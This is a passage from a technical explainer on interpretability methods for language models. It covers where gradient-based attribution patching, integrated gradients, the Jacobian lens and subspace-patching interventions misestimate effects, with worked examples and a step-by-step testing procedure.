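The estimate is attractive because it takes little computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass to measure the effect of patching each one, while attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

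The Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ accounts for how the slope begins to change as the activation moves along δ, and the remainder covers the higher-order effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the size of the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. Halving δ halves the linear estimate, but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. When δ is large, the remainder can be the largest of the three terms.

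### An example with one attention weight

When an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, the first token's weight w follows a sigmoid as its score rises, with slope w(1 − w) and second derivative w(1 − w)(1 − 2w). The table compares the Taylor estimates with the actual change in the weight:

| Starting weight | Increase in score | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Actual change |
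|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

When the first token's attention weight is 0.001, the slope is also about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that raising the token's score by 10 will add 0.01 to the weight. But the increase actually gives the token almost all of the attention. Including the quadratic term adds only 0.05 to the estimate, because the curve bends very little at the starting point.

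At a weight of 0.5, where the slope is steepest, the gradient predicts an increase of 2.5, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1. The second derivative is zero there, so adding the quadratic term doesn't change the prediction. Further terms wouldn't help either, because the Taylor series of the sigmoid converges only for score changes below about 7.6 from a weight of 0.001, and below about 3.1 from a weight of 0.5.

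If researchers use gradients to decide which components to examine, a missed effect, as in the second row, does more harm than an overstated one. They will soon discover an overstated effect when they patch the component, but they may never patch a component whose estimated effect is tiny.

Activation plateaus could cause missed effects in the same way, because a gradient calculated before the jump between two prompts contains little information about the output after the jump.

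### Cancellation between paths

A gradient estimate can also be far off when it is nearly right along every path through the network, if the effects of those paths nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit of the correct answer by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true effect.

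Near-cancellations of this kind are plausible in language models, because later layers often counteract what earlier ones contribute. Kramár and colleagues looked for them among the MLP neurons whose effects attribution patching had most underestimated. Of the three neurons they highlighted, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

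### Where linear estimates work well

The size of the error depends strongly on what the experimenter replaces. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with actual patches in models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. In the tests below, they replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random token, patched one component at a time and measured the log probability of the correct next token. The ranges give the median relative errors in different models:

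| What the patch replaces | First-order error | Error with the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| One MLP neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| One MLP neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 42–45% | 14% |

One head or neuron usually changes only a small part of the residual stream, which may be why later layers respond almost in proportion to the change. Linear estimates were also accurate for individual SAE features in GPT-2 small. At two layers, their correlation with the true effects was above 0.999, although a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation.

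#### Which nonlinearity causes the error?

Results for neurons show that a single nonlinear function can greatly increase the error of a first-order estimate. The experimenters patched neurons before and after the activation function, with nothing else between the two places in the models tested. Replacing the value before the function therefore has exactly the same true effect as replacing the matching value after it. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the first-order error was 35% before the function and 6% after it, so the difference must come from treating the activation function as linear.

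This conflicts with the paper's main conclusion, that most of the error comes from later layers rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. Zhang and Wang tried to correct the estimates by predicting the error for a neuron as ½f″(z)δ², where f″ is the second derivative of the neuron's activation function and z is its input. This made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%. But the formula predicts the error in the neuron's output, which must be multiplied by the gradient of M with respect to that output to get the error in M. The failed correction therefore doesn't show that later layers are responsible.

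Another of their measurements points to the activation function as a source of the error. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after the MLP, the error for a neuron's input was still 33% when they measured a raw logit. Later layers may still cause most of the error for head outputs and residual-stream activations, which don't pass through a nonlinearity of their own where they are patched.

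#### Errors on the most important heads

Most attention heads have little effect on any one prompt, so their low median error is limited evidence that gradients predict large effects well. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task.

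For example, attribution patching badly underestimated the effect of a head that helps GPT-2 small detect a repeated name (the twelfth head in the fifth layer). The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 50 prompts, the head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

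Attribution patching still ranked heads fairly well overall. On the same task, its top 20 included 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects.

### Calculating the nearest nonlinearity exactly

If most of the error comes from one nonlinear function, the experimenter can calculate that function exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after it. Kramár and colleagues did this for attention in 2024. An attention score is the dot product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from another. When a patch changes a query or key, their method computes the new attention weights and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the two-token example, this method would use the actual change of 0.96 instead of the predicted 0.01.

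Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less total computation than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the reduction in missed effects. It doesn't fix errors that arise after the attention weights, because it still uses a linear estimate for the rest of the network.

To reduce cancellation, the researchers repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. In the earlier example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant. The average is useful for finding candidates but a poor measure of effect size, because a component whose paths really cancel also gets a high score.

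Kramár and colleagues therefore use all these estimates to choose what to patch. They rank the components by estimated effect and run actual patches from the top of the list, which weeds out components whose effects were overestimated. To check for effects the estimates missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and derive a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

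Zhang and Wang later compared their own version of this method with the second-order correction on Pythia-410M. Their version reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. However, they patched the outputs of heads, and calculating attention weights exactly only helps with patches to queries and keys.

### Adding up gradients along the path

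Another solution is to calculate the gradient at many points along the path instead of only at the start. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, to explain how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. The method compares the input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) as an example of a misleading gradient. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond that. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrating the slope from x = 0 to x = 2 gives the correct change of 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second.

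For an activation that moves from a to a + δ, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ) · δ dt,

where g(a + tδ) is the gradient after a fraction t of the path. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends the method to activations inside a network. The identity is exact even if the response has a plateau and a jump, provided that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere along the path.

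Experimenters approximate the integral with a sum. In the attention example, they can divide the score increase of 10 into five equal parts and use the slope at the middle of each. This gives an estimated change of 0.96 from a starting weight of 0.001 and 0.50 from a starting weight of 0.5, both matching the actual changes to two decimal places. A narrow jump needs more points, since widely spaced ones could miss it. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that keeping the error below 5% usually requires 20 to 300 gradients.

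#### The cost for individual components

Estimating the effect of patching one head requires a path along which only that head changes, so every head needs its own set of gradients. With ten points per path, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

Patching a head directly gives the same effect with one forward pass, so integrating gradients along a separate path for each head is a poor way to obtain it. However, the individual gradients show where along the path the output changes.

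#### What the total leaves unexplained

Moving all components along the path together takes much less computation, because each backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. The components' contributions add up to the total change in the output, but one component's contribution can differ from the effect of patching it alone.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) as its inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight path, x₁ is the smaller input, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole increase of 1. If the inputs change one at a time, the output increases only at the second change, so averaging over both orders assigns ½ to each input. Patching either input alone at the starting point has no effect. The three results differ because the inputs interact, and the total change doesn't determine how much of it to assign to each input.

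Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path by listing properties that a good method should have and offering a proof that only theirs has them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. The paper gives four new sets of properties that do identify the method uniquely within a class of alternatives. Such proofs can justify a rule for dividing the credit, but they don't show that the activations along the straight path resemble any that real text produces.

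### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching by adding ½ δᵀHδ. Differentiating g · δ gives the product Hδ directly, so they don't have to compute the whole Hessian H, which would be huge. On Pythia-410M, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

For large perturbations, they divide the path into K equal steps and apply the second-order formula at the start of each. This cuts the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The table gives the errors on the five most important heads for some of the tasks:

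| Model and task | First-order | Quadratic term added | Five second-order steps | Ten gradients along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

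The quadratic term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the perturbations were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

The remaining errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. The path integral for a single head should converge to the head's true effect, so its error should approach zero as the number of gradients grows. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 gradients and 18.5% with 35. Using too few gradients can't easily explain this. Possible causes include rounding and a difference between the intervention in the actual patches and the one in the integral.

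#### Interactions between heads

The correction takes little compute only if all heads are corrected in one calculation, and that calculation can include interactions between them. Suppose M = xy, x and y both start at 0, and the patch would raise each to 1. Raising either one alone leaves M at 0. But the Hessian times the joint perturbation (1, 1) is (1, 1), so each component receives a correction of ½.

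A separate calculation for each head avoids this problem but takes a forward pass and two backward passes, more computation than the actual patch. Zhang and Wang describe the computation both per head and as a single calculation for all heads, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in computation applies to effects measured in isolation.

#### Can the quadratic term reveal a bad estimate?

The paper also divides the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate, and uses a large ratio as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. In the attention example with a score increase of 10, the ratio is about 5 at a starting weight of 0.001, where the estimate is indeed inaccurate. At a starting weight of 0.5 the ratio is 0, although the estimate is five times too large. The ratio is therefore better for detecting that a curve is about to bend than that it will saturate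 later.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components, if their errors are similar to those of the patched ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Its method patches a small sample of components, chosen to include both large and small estimated effects, and calculates the median error in the sample. It then adds this median to the estimate for every unpatched component, and uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

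For example, if the errors in a sample of five components are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the method adds 0.02 to the other estimates. Using the mean would add 0.096, mostly because of the component with an error of 0.40.

The researchers tested this on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, using 256 exact patches for the 14,336 neurons in a layer. They compared it with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The average error was 17% lower on the name task, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on a test of grammatical agreement. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

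The sample has to include components with small estimates. When the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. The shared correction makes the estimates of many modest effects more accurate, but it can't be used to identify which unchecked component matters most, because adding the same number to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

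#### Errors that recur across prompts

The gradient's error for a component can also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured this error for attention heads on some prompts and used it to correct estimates of the heads' average effects on other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured only 13–18% of the heads, so a minority of heads must have caused most of the error.

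On the name task, however, the same correction increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 52%. The researchers had mainly measured each head on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the average error on those prompts can differ from the average over all prompts. They also estimate that, even on tasks where the correction helps, it justifies the computation it requires only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. With fewer prompts, it is better to use that computation to patch more components directly.

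### Predicting a patch or predicting a change in the text

Even a perfect estimate of a patch's effect can differ from the effect of changing the prompt, because the patch replaces only part of what the new prompt would change. Hu, Wang and colleagues encountered this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) when they tried to predict which rewordings of multiple-choice questions would make Qwen3-32B answer wrongly.

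The first test used a gradient at the last token, halfway through the network. The gradient almost never predicted that an answer would change, although 193 of 2,394 rewordings made a correct answer wrong. It was also worse at ranking the rewordings by risk than the model's original lead for the correct answer. Curvature in the later layers or changes at other token positions could have caused this failure.

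A later experiment separated the two. For 601 pairs of an original question and a rewording, the researchers took the last token's activation after layer 54 of 64 from the reworded run and inserted it into the original run. They measured the change in the logit difference between the correct answer and its strongest rival:

| Quantity | Average size |
|---|---|
| Effect of the actual patch | 0.90 |
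| Error of a single gradient | 0.18 |
| Error of gradients added up along the path | 0.13 |
| Effect of the full rewording | 1.15 |
| Difference between the full rewording and the patch | 0.39 |

The single gradient's estimate was off by about a fifth of the patch's average effect, and integration removed about a quarter of that error. The rest is unlikely to come from using too few integration steps, because doubling them from 8 to 16 changed the integral by only 0.0016. Rounding could explain much of the remaining error if the logits were between 16 and 32, because the network ran in bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers in that range are 0.125 apart.

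The difference between the patch and the full rewording was more than twice the error of the single gradient. A more accurate derivative or integral can't reduce this difference, because both apply to a run where all the other tokens still come from the original question.

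## What can be inferred about stored information from a network's response?

A response curve shows how the output depends on an activation, but it doesn't directly show what information the activation contains. Suppose researchers are interested in whether a film review is positive. They could make three different claims about this information:

- An observer can decode it from the activation.
- The network uses it on this input.
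- The network would respond to a large enough change in it.

Researchers can decode a property from an activation without perturbing it, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, and a flexible probe may compute something that the network never does. For example, if an activation encodes the numbers 7 and 12, a nonlinear probe could learn to output 84 even if the network never multiplies them.

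To find out whether the network uses a piece of information on a particular input, we need to know what the output would be if that information were different. Suppose the component of the activation along a direction d is about 4 for positive reviews and −4 for negative ones, and the output switches when the component crosses 0. At 4, the response curve has a slope of zero and a step of length 1 doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the component's sign. The relevant perturbation has a length of about 8, the distance between the typical values for positive and negative reviews.

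The table shows what different response curves suggest about the last two claims. None of them settles the first, which takes a probe.

| Response along d | Does the network use the information on this input? | Would it respond to a large enough change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at all sizes | Evidence against use along d at this position | Not within the tested range |
| Flat, then abrupt | Supported if the edge lies between the two natural values | Yes |
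| Steep at once | Supported if d carries the information and the change stays within the natural range | Yes |
| Changes only far from natural activations | No evidence of use | Yes, but perhaps never on real text |

A flat curve is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because it may store the same information along another direction or at another token, or use it much later in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. They added a vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its answer where it reported the thought. An experimenter who measured only the first few predictions would have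 missed the effect.

### The Jacobian lens

The "lightning" vector came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which describes an activation by the words it tends to make the model produce. Gurnee and colleagues first compute how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer activation at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They then average this Jacobian over both positions and over 1,000 prompts:

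J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and convert it into token probabilities with the model's usual output matrix W:

softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

In one test, the model was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token in the readout at several layers.

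An older method, the logit lens, converts the activation into tokens directly, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. Another, the tuned lens, uses a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to give the final answer early and miss intermediate steps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that J-lens directions are useful for interventions, whereas the two older lenses are mainly useful for decoding. The limitations it lists are that the J-lens reads single tokens and works best in only some layers. In Claude, the readouts are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network.

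#### What a readout says about use

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it uses the concept in that context. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over prompts to keep the general tendency. The same matrix J_ℓ then applies to every prompt, so a readout doesn't show how the network would respond to a perturbation on a particular prompt.

Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the readout's top tokens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. The model evidently had the grammatical information in both cases.

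Interventions give more direct evidence of whether a network uses stored information. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the direction for the model's choice with the direction for another item made it say "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". In a larger test, they split each concept's vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the J-lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell from 5% to zero.

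However, the comparison used perturbations rescaled to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling amplified it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect at equal length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

### What averaging can remove

An average of derivatives can be small even if each derivative is large, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the derivative of a logit along one direction is 2 in half of all prompts and −2 in the other half. The average is 0. A second direction with a derivative of 0.5 in every prompt has a larger average, 0.5, even though a small step along it changes the logit only a quarter as much in any one prompt.

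Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. For a unit direction v,

|J_ℓ v| = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c,

where a is the average size of the response to a small step. The factor ρ_τ is near 1 if the response points the same way at all later tokens, and ρ_c is near 1 if it also points the same way in different contexts. Both can fall to 0 if the responses cancel. The lens therefore gives the most weight to directions with large and consistent effects. This fits its success with topics and instructions, which stay relevant over many tokens, but information whose effect depends on context could go missing.

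The researchers tested the theory on two-layer transformers that tracked three hidden states in an artificial sequence. They varied how long the states persisted, how quickly they rotated through their values and how much their effect depended on context. The lens ranked the three states in the predicted order almost every time. But these are toy models, and the theory describes only the response to infinitesimal steps. The paper's evidence from large models is that the singular values of the average Jacobian look different from those of individual Jacobians in four language models. This supports the paper's claim that the average need not behave like the Jacobian of any actual prompt.

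#### Averaging over a threshold

Averaging over prompts can partly correct for activation plateaus if some natural activations lie near the edge. Suppose the output switches very steeply from 0 to 1 when the component c along d crosses 0. The slope is then almost zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the average slope is approximately the density of natural activations at c = 0. The result depends on how the components are distributed:

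| Natural values of c | Average slope | Slope of the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two equal clusters around −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

Both rows use the same network, and the two distributions have the same variance. In the second row, the component determines the output almost perfectly, but almost no activations lie where the curve is steep.

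*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two slopes agree in the first row. If activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output. Yan and colleagues interpret the J-lens as an approximation to that prediction. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, since a few components are much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues derive an error term for other distributions. They report that in Qwen3-8B, both this error and the error from nonlinearity shrink in layers closer to the output, which could help explain why the lens works poorly in early layers. But their total error adds a squared error in activations to a squared error in slopes, which have different units, so its size is hard to interpret.

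Averaging over token positions also adds noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. The lens read out intermediate concepts more accurately when they built it from only the top 10–20% of positions by this measure.

### Is a direction with zero slope inert?

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) call a direction v causally inert on an input if Jv = 0, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. By this definition, a thresholded direction is inert wherever its response curve is flat. In the film-review example, the sentiment direction would be inert on almost every review, even though the output depends on it.

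Sarkar and Deka describe a whole layer by averaging JᵀJ over inputs and calculating the effective rank of the result, which is roughly the number of directions with a substantial slope. Because JᵀJ depends on the squared slope, positive and negative effects don't cancel as they do in the J-lens. Thresholded directions still count for little, because squaring a slope near zero makes it even smaller. Real plateaus usually have a low slope rather than a slope of exactly zero, so the more likely error is ranking a thresholded direction below one that has a smaller effect at natural sizes.

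Sarkar and Deka use attribution patching to score SAE latents instead of computing the full matrix, and count a latent as causally active if its score exceeds a threshold. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in an SAE with 16,384 latents pass, which makes the other 98% "inert" by construction. They then apply the same threshold to larger SAEs. An SAE with 64 times as many latents has 15.6 times as many that activate on text, but only 4.35 times as many that are causally active. From the way this growth slows, they estimate that about 1,990 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions are causally active. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, so it includes values above the number of dimensions.

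Their checks on 1,000 latents compared these scores with the effects of finite changes. The correlation was 0.84 for actual patches, but only 0.36 for setting a latent to zero and 0.19 for setting it to its mean. The 0.36 is notable because the score multiplies the gradient by the latent's full strength, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of setting the latent to zero. Thresholds could cause the mismatch, as could cancellation between paths through the network.

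"Locally inert" would be a more accurate term for these directions. To show that a direction is inert over the natural range, an experimenter would have to move activations across that range and measure the output.

### What local readouts get right

Local derivatives can still predict which tokens a small change will promote or suppress. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DV-Lens* for individual columns of a model's weight matrices. Each column is the vector that one input adds to the matrix's output when that input is active. The method multiplies the column by a Jacobian for the rest of the network and converts the result into a predicted change in each token's logit.

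The researchers compared these predictions with the changes they measured after small increments, in 720 cases from nine models. They checked whether each logit moved in the predicted direction and whether the method identified the 32 tokens that rose most and the 32 that fell most:

| Cases | Agreement on sign | Overlap of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| Earliest layers tested | 94.5% | 21.4% |
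| Latest layers tested | 99.96% | 67.2% |
| Attention keys | 94.7% | 20.9% |
| MLPs | 99.7% | 56.5% |

The overlap is far above chance, which would be less than 0.1%. Many of the misses were close, with 61% of the predicted tokens among the 128 that actually changed most. Both measures improve closer to the output, where fewer nonlinear layers remain.

The paper compares the agreement on sign with a chance level of 50%, which may be too low. If an increment raises most logits together, even a crude prediction will get most of the signs right. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this agreement wouldn't be evidence about the model's choice of words. Subtracting the average logit change before comparing the signs would remove the problem.

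A derivative and a finite difference on the same prompt should agree almost perfectly if the step is short enough and rounding is negligible. The top tokens overlapped little, so curvature, rounding or differences between prompts must have affected their order. Because the increments were small, the test can't show whether the readouts would predict a response beyond a plateau edge.

Cui and colleagues also edited the weights to remove an answer, promote another one or swap the two. At the best setting for each edit, removal succeeded in 61 of 66 cases, promotion in 28 and swapping in 23. Removing an answer is an easier test than producing a particular new one, because general damage to the model can also remove an answer.

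### Interventions with effects the network doesn't normally produce

Small steps can miss information that the network uses, while large or optimised interventions can make the network appear to use information that it doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies this in experiments that copy part of an activation from one run into another. Copying a well-chosen part often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. Researchers have often taken the larger effect as evidence that the part isolates the relevant concept.

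A common method for choosing the part is distributed alignment search (DAS). It trains a direction d so that copying only the component along d from a source run makes the model give the source's answer. Let Δ be the difference between the source activation and the original one, and let w be the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer over the original answer. Copying the component along d adds (d · Δ)d to the original activation, so to first order the effect is

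e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The sum of these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions is w · Δ, the first-order effect of copying the whole activation. The effect of one direction can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is negative.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does copying only the component along Δ. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and copying only the component at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.21. The effect is larger along the halfway direction because copying along it also moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is the same in both runs.

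The effect can come entirely from such a movement. If w = (0, 1), the output depends only on the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation then has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* described this kind of illusion in 2023, using a direction that combines a component that doesn't affect the output with one that doesn't change with the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether this explains one of the cases in that paper.

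#### How much does the training objective add?

When all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to copying the whole activation, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the average activation difference and the gradient. The ratio is 1 at 0°, 1.2 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will tend to find a direction near this maximum.

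The researchers tested this at the final activation, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula predicted a maximum of 3.14 times the effect of replacing the input, and DAS reached 3.0 times. They then changed the objective from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of replacing the input. Across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, this brought the learned effects close to that target.

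At most places inside the network, DAS with the usual objective had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, which had no significant effect at some of those places. Most of the extra effect came through attention, because a learned direction can make attention heads attend to a token that they don't attend to under an ordinary patch.

Many directions can match the effect of the whole activation, so a match doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. In the example with w = (1, 1), copying along w also has an effect of exactly 1, although half of the movement is along the coordinate that the input doesn't change. The whole-activation effect isn't a strict limit either. In Pythia-410M, copying the complete activations at two words changed the output by about 120% as much as replacing the entire input, probably because the mixture of two runs was unnatural.

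Steering vectors and directions found by MELBO have no source run, so experimenters can't compare their effects with those of a whole natural activation in this way and need other evidence that the perturbed activation resembles one from real text.

### Did the intervention change the intended information?

In experiments that use a probe to choose an intervention, often called causal probing, the intervention may also change too little of the intended information or too much of something else.

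Suppose a network classifies reviews using two directions in its activations. The component along each direction is 4 for positive reviews and −4 for negative ones, and the output switches when the sum of the two components crosses 0. A probe could classify reviews almost perfectly from the first component alone. But setting that component to zero for a positive review only lowers the sum from 8 to 4, so the output stays the same. The network does use the first component, but the second carries the same information and is enough to determine the output.

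The probe's training data can cause the opposite error. If most of the positive examples are film reviews and most of the negative ones are restaurant reviews, the probe's direction will partly represent the topic. Moving an activation along that direction may then change the output because the topic changed, rather than because of the property the probe was trained to detect.

Separate probes can detect both problems. After the intervention, a probe trained on other examples should classify the sentiment as reversed, and probes for topic and style should give the same outputs as before. The original probe isn't a reliable test, because moving the activations far enough along its direction will always change its output.

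### A procedure for testing one claim

To see how these checks fit together, suppose an experimenter wants to test whether a model uses sentiment along direction d at layer 10 to choose between "good" and "bad" after a review that ends "Overall, the film was". Here d is the difference between the average activations on positive and negative reviews.

1. **Measure the natural range.** On new reviews, the components along d are around 4 for positive reviews and −4 for negative ones, and almost all lie between −7 and 7. A probe can therefore decode the sentiment, and the relevant perturbation has a length of about 8.

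2. **Sweep the size in both directions.** The experimenter moves each positive review's activation by up to 16 towards negative sentiment and up to 16 the other way. Only the first movement should make "bad" more likely than "good". If both did so at similar sizes, general damage would be a better explanation.

3. **Compare with random directions.** The controls have the same covariance as natural activations, and the experimenter applies them at the same sizes. This shows whether d is special or whether any realistic direction would have the same effect.

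4. **Record the threshold for each prompt.** Here the threshold is the size at which "bad" overtakes "good", since an average over prompts could hide the switch:

| Review | Component at the start | Threshold towards negative sentiment | Component at the threshold | Median threshold for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 14 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 | 12 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 15 |
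| D | 5.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 | 13 |
| E | 3.8 | none up to 16 | – | 14 |

5. **Check the end point.** The experimenter moves each activation to a component of −4, the typical value for a negative review. It should then be about as close to its nearest natural activation as natural activations are to each other. The experimenter also copies the whole activation from a matching negative review. If this lowers the logit difference between "good" and "bad" by 5 and the movement along d lowers it by 3.5, the effect of d is plausible. A drop of 9 would suggest an inflated effect.

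For reviews A to D, the thresholds range from 3.5 to 5.3, but the output always switches when the component is just below 0. This suggests that the network treats the component as a choice between two categories, and that the boundary lies between the two natural clusters. A gradient at the starting point could have been close to zero for all four reviews. If the output had switched at a length of 14, the component would have been around −10, outside its natural range, and the switch would have shown only that the network can respond to d.

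If copying the whole activation from a negative review into review E makes the model prefer "bad", the relevant information is at this position but not only along d. If copying it has no effect, the model may be using sentiment information from earlier tokens. In both cases, the experimenter should limit the claim about d to reviews like A to D.
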